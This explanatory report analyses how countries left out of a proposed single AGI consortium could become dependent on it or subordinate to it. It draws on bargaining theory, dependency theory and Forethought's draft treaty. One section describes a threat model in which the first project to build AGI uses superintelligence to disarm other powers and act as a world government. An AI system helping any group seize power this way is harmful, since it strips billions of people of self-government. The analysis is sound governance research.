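# Dependence and subordination of states excluded from a single AGI project

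## What a single AGI project would be and who would be outside it

Under a proposed single AGI project, one consortium of governments would build the most advanced artificial intelligence and nobody else could legally do so. Researchers have published several designs since 2023. The later ones start with the United States and a handful of its allies, which would leave most countries outside the project, or inside it with little say. In exchange, some designers offer outsiders a share of what the project produces.

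### The basic terms

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and people use the term loosely. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither offered a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Plans for a joint project need a more precise definition. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan much more concrete than most, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, at any level of expertise, and more cheaply. A model that outperforms most mathematicians but cannot replace a nurse would not meet this definition.

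Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run them, and it is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 needed. Training on that scale takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that restricts nuclear exports, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. This concentration explains why the designs for a single project would control chips and large training runs,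 and mostly leave researchers and code unregulated.

Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, and an open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. With API access, the customer instead uses the model over the internet while the supplier keeps the weights and can end the service. A joint project could work either way. Belfield imagines it serving users in participating countries directly, or sending the weights under guard to licensed bodies in each country, much as a central enrichment plant ships uranium fuel to power stations. A country that holds the weights would still have a working model if its relations with the supplier soured, whereas a country with only API access could lose the model entirely.

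### Why anyone wants just one

Companies that build frontier AI compete with one another, so a company that pauses to test its system risks falling behind one that doesn't. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) presents a unified project as a solution, since a single developer could trade speed against safety research without the risk of a rival overtaking it. Forethought makes the same argument more urgently, because it expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically at some point and thinks that being able to pause for even a few months during that period could be hugely valuable. A single project could also protect its model weights from theft more easily. If several governments oversaw it, no single one could easily use AGI to set up a dictatorship.

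Forethought also lists bureaucracy, slower innovation and the concentration of power as drawbacks of a single project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that a successful global project could become a powerful entity relative to any one of its member states. This concern is about members, but non-members would face the same entity without a seat in it.

Other papers discuss alternatives to a single international project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under the direct control of the US government alone, of the kind a US congressional commission had in mind in 2024 when it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments postpone the most powerful systems, potentially for decades. The single international project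 falls between these two, and much of its appeal rests on the belief that the US would refuse to postpone and might well choose to build AGI alone.

### Three designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the oldest of the three main designs, a single highly secure facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban every other training run above a set size and have cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. The suggested limit was 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 had already used. Members would share the benefits equitably among themselves and withhold advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, from states that did not sign. Any country could join, but Hausenloy and colleagues expected security to limit openness. They suggested that many states take part in the ban and only a few in the most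 advanced research, so most states under the ban would not see inside the facility. They set aside the question of whether the plan was politically feasible.

Belfield proposes a partnership of the US, its allies and private companies, and he takes feasibility much more seriously. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get limited access while the US gets priority. He thinks it unlikely that the partners would vote. The US government would make the decisions and either inform its allies or consult them beforehand, and allies could complain or leave. The computing clusters would be in the US, under American guard. Over time, chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership, which would draw in the remaining private developers without a formal ban. Adversaries, especially China, would remain outside. Belfield ranks this arrangement ahead of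 a private project and a purely national one on legitimacy, safety and three other criteria, but last on feasibility. He discusses other countries outside the alliance only in a footnote, which says that the bargaining power of the Global South needs further research.

The "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory, is loosely related to these plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes it as many countries and companies pooling their resources in one civilian effort.

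Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its proposed AGI project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. In 1964 the US signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It preferred a small group because that would be quicker, and expected developing countries to accept American terms later without much trouble. In exchange for the interim terms, it promised to renegotiate, and did so in the definitive agreements of 1973, which reduced its influence considerably. "Intelsat for AGI" would likewise start with a small group and interim terms, and would replace those terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Unlike satellites, however, AGI might give the US the means to make itself unchallengeable before the talks resumed.

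### Who gets what under the Forethought draft

Forethought's plan includes a draft treaty in plain English, which makes it possible to see what each kind of country would owe and receive.

| Class | Who belongs | Duties | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | The US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | Contribute money, goods or services; train models above 10^27 operations only with the project's approval and under its oversight | A fixed stake with votes, the project's data centres on their territory, and everything in the next two rows |
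| Non-founding members | Any government or economic area that buys a stake and accepts the rules; large companies may invest without votes | The same | Profits in proportion to investment, some influence for governments, and the right to buy frontier chips |
| Non-members in good standing | States outside the project that keep to its conditions | No attempt to train above 10^27 operations without permission, in a way others can verify; no cyberattacks or other aggression against members | A small share of profits, API access to models the project chooses to release, trade in AI-made products, a promise to respect their sovereignty, and a "fair share" of newly valuable resources |
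| States not in good standing | States that break those conditions | None | None, and exclusion from all AI-related trade |

Five of the nine founders already share secret intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan should come first in the second group because its company TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, but Forethought leaves it out to improve the chances that China will join. Taiwan could still buy in later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, and China and the European Union would also get invitations. An invitation wouldn't guarantee admission, because the project could vote to reject an applicant that was ready to pay and follow the rules.

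The threshold of 10^27 operations is about fifty times what training GPT-4 took, so outsiders could keep training a wide range of smaller models. The project could change the threshold as it learned more about what a given amount of compute can do, and a state in good standing would have to accept the new one.

The restriction on chips may be the heavier one. Only members could buy frontier chips, which the draft defines as Nvidia's H100 or anything better. Even a non-member that kept every rule would therefore lose the right to buy a chip that Hausenloy and colleagues described in 2023 as available to most commercial buyers in the world. It would have to meet more and more of its needs through the API. Forethought's summary of the plan offers non-members "cheap restricted API access", but the treaty text only lets them buy access. It sets no price or minimum quantity and doesn't guarantee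 that the best models will be on offer.

Members would also make a broader sovereignty commitment, promising not to use AI, or capabilities that come from it, to violate any country's national sovereignty or to persecute people on its soil. This promise would cover only states in good standing, as decided by a vote of the project's governors, who would represent countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. A state could lose good standing for unapproved training, which inspectors could check, or for "other aggressive action", which the draft does not define. A state accused of such action would have no court to go to.

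Forethought's plan calls its proposed membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give more than one country real influence over AGI. A note in *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, gives the two premises of this argument: no such project can succeed without the US, and the US would not accept less influence than the draft gives it. If both are true, the realistic alternative to a project with nine founders is one country making all the decisions.

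Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds an argument that doesn't depend on American stubbornness. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million. Including all eight billion adds only a further factor of ten to a hundred, so on this argument most of the gain in moral diversity comes from the first step. This is a fair point about the range of values that would shape the far future, but if the coalition stopped there, billions of people would be unrepresented and their governments would deal with the project as customers.

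The plan's author expects many of its specifics to be wrong. He has grown more hesitant about the whole idea since writing it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may do more to make AI safe. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the work as unfinished and says the organisation doesn't plan to take it further. The plan is still the clearest statement available of what a state outside such a project would be asked to accept.

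### How things stand in December 2026

No single AGI project exists. Several competing American companies lead the field, and Chinese open-weight models follow some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, the lag was 177 days. The true gap may be greater because companies can have stronger unreleased models. It also varies by field. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

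The leading companies have proposed coordination. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes an industry body that would resemble the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. Altman and Pachocki write in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that there should ultimately be an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also called for a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries that "participate and follow the rules". None of these proposals would merge the companies or give anyone a monopoly, though Altman's forum, like Forethought's idea of good standing, is based on access in return for compliance.

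As of December 2026, a government with enough chips can download a model about three months behind the best and run it without anyone's permission. Under the Forethought draft, a Chinese company could not train a successor above the threshold unless the project approved, and the project would decide whether to publish any weights of its own. The freely available models would slowly go out of date. The draft may therefore seem generous compared with an American monopoly, but countries outside the project would lose the access to near-frontier models that they have now.

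### Dependence and subordination

How much a state would be giving up depends on whether it became dependent or also subordinate, a distinction that the proposals don't draw. A state is dependent if it relies on a supplier that would be hard to replace, and subordinate if that dependence lets the supplier shape its decisions on other matters. Belfield mentions that France's aircraft carrier launches its planes with an American-designed catapult. France depends on the United States for the catapult, but it would be subordinate only if Washington could use the catapult to change French policy on, say, trade.

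A country whose hospitals and tax offices ran on the project's API would be dependent on it. The draft wouldn't necessarily make that country subordinate, because its conditions for good standing concern only frontier training and aggression against members. But members would apply those conditions, and if they came to treat an unwelcome tariff or a hostile vote at the United Nations as a reason to doubt a country's standing, the country would have to consider that it might lose its AI supply whenever it disagreed with them.

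Forethought argues that very fast AI progress could, in the extreme case, turn the first project to build AGI into a de facto world government, able to manoeuvre other states into doing what it wants without using force. Forethought therefore wants outsiders to receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. Before signing, any excluded state would have to decide whether these could make up for its loss of power. Nobody has run an AGI monopoly, so the evidence has to come from partial analogies: American limits on foreign access to AI in 2025 and 2026, the COVAX scheme for sharing Covid vaccines, international reserves of nuclear fuel, and the International Monetary Fund.

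## How unequal need for access becomes bargaining power

When two countries gain from trading with each other, either can hurt the other by stopping. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, argues that this gives the country that needs the trade less power over the one that needs it more. Hirschman's main case was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. The possibility of losing that trade could influence Bulgarian ministers even if Germany never threatened to end it.

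Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports on a working paper in which the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Leverage therefore also depends a good deal on what a country sells and whether its customers could buy it elsewhere.

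Keohane and Nye's *Power and interdependence* (2012, first published in 1977) gives the standard way of thinking about this. In their terms, a country is sensitive if a change abroad hurts it before its government has had time to alter its policies, and vulnerable if the change still hurts after the government has done what it can. Two countries might each import 35 percent of their oil and suffer equally when the price jumps. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other can't, only the second is very vulnerable. Vulnerability matters more for power than sensitivity does.

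American grain sales to the Soviet Union between 1972 and 1975 show the difference. Soviet purchases drove up US grain prices, so the American economy was highly sensitive to them. But the US government had tolerable alternatives to selling, such as storing the grain or giving more food aid, while the Soviets would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat if they hadn't bought it. Keohane and Nye point out that this let the US government use grain as a bargaining tool, provided that the interest groups who profited from the sales did not control its policy.

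A ministry that lost API access to an AI model would face disruption at first, whatever it did. If its engineers could move everything to an open-weight model within a few months, with little loss of quality, the country would be sensitive to the cutoff but not very vulnerable to it.

### What the country pays

John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution gives a formula for this. Nash showed that an agreement that meets a few reasonable conditions, such as leaving no possible gains unclaimed and treating equally placed parties equally, must be the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus its outside option, the best it could do without a deal.

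Let V be the value of access to the country, A the value of its best alternative, and p the price it pays for access. The country gains V − A − p. If the consortium loses nothing when there is no deal, and supplying one more customer costs it nothing, it gains p. The product (V − A − p) × p is largest when the two gains are equal, so the country pays half the difference in value between access and its best alternative, or p = (V − A) / 2.

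| Situation | Value of access | Best alternative | Payment | What the country keeps | Loss if access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good alternative | 100 | 95 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Poor alternative | 100 | 70 | 15 | 85 | 15 |
| Frontier advances, alternative doesn't | 200 | 70 | 65 | 135 | 65 |

These invented numbers show why people can disagree about whether an outsider benefits from a monopoly. When the frontier advances, the country with the poor alternative becomes much richer, keeping 135 instead of 85, but it also has much more to lose. A government that would accept a loss of 15 to keep an unpopular law might well repeal the law to avoid a loss of 65.

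Low prices don't remove this problem. If the consortium charged nothing, the country would keep all 200, and losing access would then leave it 130 worse off. Free access is better for the country while it lasts, but it gives the consortium a larger threat in any later dispute.

The supplier can also ask for something other than money in return for access. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave a recent example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Britain and the United States had signed a technology agreement that included building data centres, and in December 2025 the United States brought food safety standards into the talks. A country that relaxed its food rules to keep its access to AI would have moved from dependence to subordination.

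The even split is an assumption. A consortium that could name a final price and walk away might get nearly all of the 130, leaving the country barely better off than if it had refused. The assumption could also understate the country's share. Keohane and Nye warn that unequal dependence gives only a first approximation of who has the advantage. The weaker state may care more about the issue and be willing to suffer more, as North Vietnam was when the United States tried to coerce it. It may also be more united than a large state whose ministries want different things. A consortium of nine founders could be divided in the same way, since some of them might not want to punish a good customer over a dispute with another founder.

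### How a ban freezes the alternative

In the table's last row, the frontier doubles in value and the alternative stays at 70. This would be unusual in an open market, because competitors learn from one another. Suppose that without a ban on rival training, they would have raised the alternative to 190. The country would then pay 5 for the frontier AI. With a ban that holds the alternative at 70, it pays 65 for the same AI.

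Forethought notes that proposals for an international project generally include such a ban, requiring all frontier development to take place inside the project. A government might not need to pass a new law to impose one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the US president could effectively ban frontier training outside a government project by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of supplies needed for national defence. An American law can't forbid training in Brazil, but a Brazilian company would have difficulty training a frontier model if the project had taken the chips.

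The freeze would be partial, since outsiders could still train models below the threshold in Forethought's draft, and those models would improve as researchers found better methods. But the project would control both the threshold and the sale of frontier chips, so it would have considerable influence over how good its buyers' own models could become. That is unusual even for a monopolist.

A narrower ban would do less damage to outsiders. Forethought has also argued that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI research, and should promote useful ones such as forecasting. Countries could then keep developing their own systems for many purposes. But Forethought isn't sure that the capabilities can be separated in this way.

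A single project would also take away the option of buying from a rival. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) describes how the split between American and Chinese AI blocs gives power to "swing countries" that both sides want. Kazakhstan has attracted investment from both, although it is in a "very precarious spot". If China joined the project, or stopped frontier training under pressure from the project, Kazakhstan would have only one possible supplier of the best AI and could not use a competing offer to negotiate better terms.

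### What the consortium needs in return

So far the consortium has lost nothing if there is no deal. Now suppose the country makes a chemical that chip factories need and can supply it at no extra cost, and securing that supply is worth B to the consortium. The consortium then gains p + B from a deal, and the country's payment falls to (V − A − B) / 2. If the country's alternative is poor and B is 30, the country pays nothing. If B is 50, the consortium pays the country 10.

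But the same chemical gives a country less bargaining power as the frontier advances. When access is worth 200 and the alternative 70, a country with a B of 30 pays 50, and would need a B of 130 to pay nothing. A deal that looked balanced at signing could become very unequal even if both parties keep to it.

AGI could also reduce B by undercutting human workers. Consortium members could use their own data centres for the call-centre work, software engineering, accountancy and scientific expertise that other countries now provide. Even military support might lose value if members could replace an ally's analysts and pilots, and later its factories, with AI and robots. If B fell from 60 to 10 while access stayed at 200 and the alternative at 70, the payment would rise from 35 to 60.

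A post on "middle powers" in Forethought's newsletter argues that close American allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea are likely to lose leverage the longer they wait to bargain. They could trade chips for access to frontier AI, but once the United States had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, it might be strong enough to back out of the deal and do without them.

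The same post also gives a reason for optimism. AI creates economic value only in combination with other things, such as factories, physical labour, specialist know-how, trusted brands and relationships with suppliers. Most of these are outside the United States. The makers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small part of the value they created, so people in other countries might receive much of the gain from AI.

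This optimistic account is reasonable for today's AI but weaker for AGI, which would itself supply labour and know-how. Buildings, minerals and working factories would still be scarce. Leicht makes a similar point about medicine, where somebody has to test the cures that AI designs and build plants to produce them. The account also assumes that several AI companies sell similar products and compete on price, whereas a single project would have no competitor to force its prices down. How trade would settle over decades is a matter for dependency theory.

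### The first project as a world government

At the end of this process, the consortium would need nothing from anyone, and Forethought describes how that could happen. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide what it should be loyal to, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AI then improves itself very quickly (an intelligence explosion), the project would soon have superintelligence while everyone else had much weaker systems. It could automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Others would regain some of this power only if the project chose to give it back.

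The bargaining model stops working at this point because it assumes a country that refuses a deal keeps its alternative, worth 70 in the example. A project with this much power could make refusing as bad for the country as it chose.

The argument holds only if developers can make AGI do what the board wants and nobody else intervenes in time. Progress must also be fast, continue long enough to produce an enormous advantage, and not depend on suppliers outside the project. Forethought does not claim to know that all this will happen, and describes another possibility in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues more confidently that once the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. That claim is too strong, because a leader could still run into diminishing returns, or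 a spy could steal the model weights.

Other countries might also stop the project by force or by withholding chipmaking parts, and could demand the weights in exchange for not doing so. In the formula, a country that can do harm is like one with something to sell, because the consortium gains by keeping it content. But Forethought thinks such threats are less likely to work against a multilateral project, which would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and could contain the whole chip supply chain. Including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea makes the project less American and also removes three of the countries best placed to bargain with it from outside.

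Desperate states might still steal model weights, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes, according to Forethought, which gives this risk as one of its main reasons for proposing large benefits for outsiders. Keohane and Nye give a precedent. When the United States exploited Japan's vulnerability to an economic embargo in 1940 and 1941, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines.

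### The frontier premium and Carnegie's four scenarios

Less dramatic outcomes depend largely on the difference between V and A. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment call this difference the "frontier premium", meaning how far the leading AI outperforms what a country could download or buy cheaply. They combine it with the speed of frontier progress to get four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

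In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly, and one company or a small group is far ahead with AI that others can't easily copy. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic improvements, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The leading companies also learn to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Washington would then have the means and the motive to restrict access to the best systems. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the beginnings of this in June 2026, when the US government temporarily cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

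The other combinations are easier on outsiders. If progress is fast but the gap is small, V and A rise together, so a country gives up little for access, though it still has to adapt its economy quickly. If the gap is large but progress is slow, the supplier can demand a lot for access, but its demands don't grow rapidly and the country has time to find something to offer. If progress is slow and the gap is small, the supplier has little power and the countries that use AI best should do well. Winter-Levy and colleagues add that the speed of progress and the size of the gap are connected, since heavy spending on compute may produce both rapid progress and a lead for whoever can afford it.

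They describe a competitive world, in which Chokepoint World is only one possible outcome. A single project with a ban on rivals would create the large gap deliberately, so only the speed of progress would remain uncertain.

### Would the market spread AI anyway?

Many analysts think this exaggerates the danger, because good AI keeps getting cheaper. The Austrian institute oiip's *The Great AI Game* argues that only the United States and China are in a race where coming first matters so much, and that other countries can get sufficient AI without building frontier models because open models keep catching up with the leaders. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* likewise calls America's opportunity to shape the spread of AI narrow and probably diminishing.

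The evidence from December 2026 mostly supports them. Open models were only about three months behind by Raschka's measure, though further behind in cybersecurity. For a tax office, a model three months behind is nearly as good as a new one, so the country's position is close to the case where it pays 2.5. The American restrictions of June also didn't last. Gahntz (2026) considers the market's structure unsettled in *Who Wins AI?*. In two of his four futures AI becomes a commodity, and in one of those it is as cheap to produce as a generic drug.

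Others question whether frontier access is worth so much. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, ridicules the idea that frontier models are at the core of all value and that Europe will be finished in five years without them. She may be right about current models, but the same case is harder to make about AGI, which by definition could do nearly every job in Europe for less than the current wage.

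A three-month gap can also matter more than it seems. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that by late May 2026 a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model, and had reportedly used it only to protect themselves against cyberattacks. If they could use such a lead to speed up research, including AI research, the lead might grow. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country worried about this would need the frontier model itself, because a model four months behind would arrive after the advantage had begun to compound. The two camps probably disagree mainly about whether leads compound this way. The three-month gap has not yet widened rapidly, which is some evidence for the optimists.

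Commercial incentives are a weaker protection than open models. A supplier that wants revenue will sell widely, but doing so also makes more customers dependent on it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that where AI's value is mainly economic, a lead is worth little until the leader spreads the technology through its own economy and, ideally, those of its allies. Even then, according to the article, the dominant country would have leverage. It would rarely cut off supply but would subtly adjust the flow, as major oil producers have done.

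A monopoly could also close the routes by which cheap AI now spreads. Leicht distinguishes followers that train their own models independently, at almost the same cost as the leaders, from those that depend on seeing and copying what the leaders do. A ban on large training runs would stop the independent followers. The project could hinder the copiers by releasing its best models late or only to customers it trusted. In CFR's expert survey, *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power*, more than 60 percent said that nationalising a frontier AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. A single project would centralise AI further than nationalising one company would.

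After a ban, excluded states could still use the open models that people had already downloaded, since no government could recall them. But this alternative to the project's AI would improve much more slowly than before. If the project started three months ahead and outsiders made no further progress, its lead would be 27 months after two years, and larger in practical terms if AI had sped up the research. An excluded state would therefore probably get its best terms before the ban took effect, while its refusal to sign could still cause the project trouble.

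## Dependency theory and an AI monopoly

Dependency theory is about what happens to poor countries that trade with rich ones on unequal terms for generations, whereas a bargaining model covers one deal at a time. Latin American economists and sociologists developed much of the theory between the late 1940s and the 1970s, when many countries that had exported coffee, copper or beef for a century were still poor. They disagreed about whether such countries could grow at all, so their work leads to several predictions about a world with a single supplier of AGI.

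### Worsening terms of trade

In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* (1950), the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch used British trade records to compare the prices of primary commodities, such as food and raw materials, with those of manufactured goods. Between 1876–80 and 1936–38, the amount of manufactures that a given quantity of commodities could buy fell from an index value of 100 to 64.1. *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye, 2003) reports that Hans Singer, an economist at the United Nations, published a similar argument in the same month as the English version of Prebisch's report. Economists now call the claim of a long decline in relative commodity prices the Prebisch-Singer thesis.

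The decline was puzzling because productivity had grown faster in industry than in farming and mining, which should have made manufactures relatively cheaper. To explain it, Prebisch gave an example in which output per worker rises by 20 percent on farms and 60 percent in factories. If prices fall in line with costs, both groups can buy 40 percent more finished goods. But if the factories' workers and owners raise their incomes by 80 percent, they can buy 68 percent more and the farmers only 12 percent more. Prebisch thought this was roughly what had happened. Unions in the industrial centre won raises in booms and kept them in slumps, which pushed the losses onto unorganised workers in the periphery, the countries that supplied the raw materials.

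AI in 2026 is closer to the example's first case, since competing companies and open models keep prices down. A single project could produce something like the second case, although unions would play little part if AGI did most of the work. Singer gave an explanation that fits AI better in a later essay on his early years at the United Nations. Drawing on his teacher Joseph Schumpeter, he argued that countries that lead in technology make near-monopoly profits on new and sophisticated goods. Schumpeter held that those profits last until imitators arrive, and a ban on training rival systems would keep imitators out.

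### What the periphery sells to the AI industry

Poorer countries supply the AI industry with minerals, electricity, land for data centres, data and cheap labour. The labour includes labelling images and transcribing recordings to train models. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined this work in four countries, including Venezuela, Brazil and Madagascar, and found that the supply chains often follow old colonial and political ties.

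A company can easily move data labelling from one country to another, so if workers become faster, it will probably cut their pay per task and keep most of the saving. It combines their work with chips and engineering from elsewhere to make a model, then sells the model back to their country at a price and in a form it chooses. The fees go abroad, which leaves the country less money for data centres and engineers, and some engineers emigrate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that researchers in poorer countries often depend on partners in better-equipped ones to get compute and to publish in leading venues. The country therefore has little chance of replacing the imported model and keeps buying access.

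AGI would probably affect peripheral countries differently depending on what they exported. Those that sold mainly data labelling would lose their market to it, while those that sold copper or electricity might get better prices, because cheap artificial labour would increase demand for the things it needed. Oil exporters made a similar gain after 1973, and Singer conceded that his prediction of falling commodity prices failed for that period if oil was included. But the oil exporters had acted together and sold to many buyers. A single AI project could be the largest buyer of several inputs and play its suppliers off against one another. Two of its founders in Forethought's draft, Australia and Canada, are large mineral exporters themselves.

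### Frank's case for breaking away

In *The Development of Underdevelopment*, Andre Gunder Frank (1966) made the more radical argument that ties to the rich "metropolis" had caused poverty. Brazil's Northeast, its North and the interior of Minas Gerais each had a golden age as an exporter. When their markets or productivity declined, investors lost interest and left them poor. São Paulo built up the largest industry in Latin America during the two world wars and the Depression, through development that Frank considered relatively autonomous. He expected foreign control to restrict its later growth, and concluded that poor countries could now develop only without most of these ties.

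On this view, a country that ran its economy on the project's AI might boom for a while, but it could not sustain the boom if the project lost interest. Frank's remedy would be to refuse the project's AI and build a weaker system at home. Brookings (2026) prefers "managed interdependence", in which a country buys from several suppliers and makes its systems easy to move between them. Under a monopoly, countries could not follow Brookings's advice for frontier models, and the monopoly's limits on training and chips would hold back the home-built systems Frank's remedy requires.

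Refusal would also mean forgoing large benefits if AGI worked. Several countries with close ties to rich economies have grown quickly, which counts against Frank's general claim. Even a sympathetic review of his career, *Andre Gunder Frank*, says that some of his claims were wrong and that parts of his work lacked evidence and rigour.

### Growth that remains dependent

The Brazilian sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso, later his country's president, thought Frank had misread what foreign companies were doing. In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1972), he argued that dependency, monopoly and development could go together. Manufacturing's share of US direct investment in Latin America rose from 18 percent in 1950 to 34 percent in 1968, and in Brazil from 44 to 69 percent. Companies such as Volkswagen wanted to sell cars to Brazilians, so they needed some Brazilians to prosper.

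But the technology for making the cars remained mostly in the rich countries, and profits returned there as royalties and licence fees. The companies also financed most of their investment in Latin America from reinvested profits and local funds. Funds from the United States made up 33 percent of that investment in 1957–59 and only 9 percent in 1963–65.

*Dependency and development in Latin America* (Cardoso and Faletto, 1979; first published in Spanish in 1969) gives Argentina and Brazil as examples of growth without control. Both countries had begun to make their own industrial machinery, but the important decisions about their industries were still made abroad. Cardoso and Faletto also argue that dependence works through people inside the country, some of whom support the foreign connection while others oppose it. Cardoso calls the local businesses that gain from it "junior partners",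 and counts some officials, soldiers and factory workers among the beneficiaries.

This is the most convincing version of dependency theory for AI. A country outside the project could become much richer by using the project's API, while the project decided what to build and whom to serve. A telecoms company that resold access, a landowner who leased out a data-centre site and a ministry that had automated its offices would all want to stay on good terms with the project. If the government considered a policy that the project disliked, these groups might lobby against it before anyone abroad made a threat. The country would be subordinate, but its political opposition might have no foreign demand to cite as evidence.

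Some of these relationships already exist. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines the "sovereign AI" packages that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments. These packages increase local control over computing and data, but they often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. They let ministers announce progress towards sovereignty and give the companies long-term customers.

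Aid can create similar ties. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership to provide grants, model credits and technical support for health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes this as a possible new layer of dependency. It recommends independent evaluation of the systems and investment in open tests that work with any company's model. Under a monopoly, such tests could still reveal poor performance, but a clinic would have no rival frontier model to switch to.

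### Core, semi-periphery and periphery

Immanuel Wallerstein (2004) placed all these countries in one world economy. The core has very profitable activities that few others can perform, while the periphery has activities in which many producers compete. The semi-periphery has a mixture of both, buying advanced goods from the core and selling simpler ones to the periphery. *Sociocultural Systems* summarises his view as being that power distorts the markets between the zones. Countries can move up, and production that was once confined to the core tends to spread outwards as others learn to do it. Textile manufacturing was among the most advanced industries in 1800 and is now often done in poor countries.

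A lasting ban would prevent frontier AI from moving outwards in this way. Countries such as India and Brazil might occupy a middle position, building applications on the project's models and selling them to poorer neighbours. They would earn more than countries that sold only minerals, but their products would stop working if the project withdrew the models they ran on.

Compute is already distributed somewhat like this. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) lists the "cloud regions", or clusters of connected data centres, of six large American and Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023, and the Nvidia chips each region offered. The data came from the companies' websites and customer interfaces. "Compute North" countries had chips suited to training AI, "Compute South" countries had older chips more useful for running finished models, and "Compute Desert"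 countries had no AI chips in the public cloud.

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by the same researchers, extends the census to nine companies that together hold about 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the paper's main results.

| | October 2023 census | Later census |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| of which in the US | 22 | 26 |
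| of which in China | 27 | 22 |
| of which in the EU | 11 | 27 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with only chips suited to running models | 13 | 9 |

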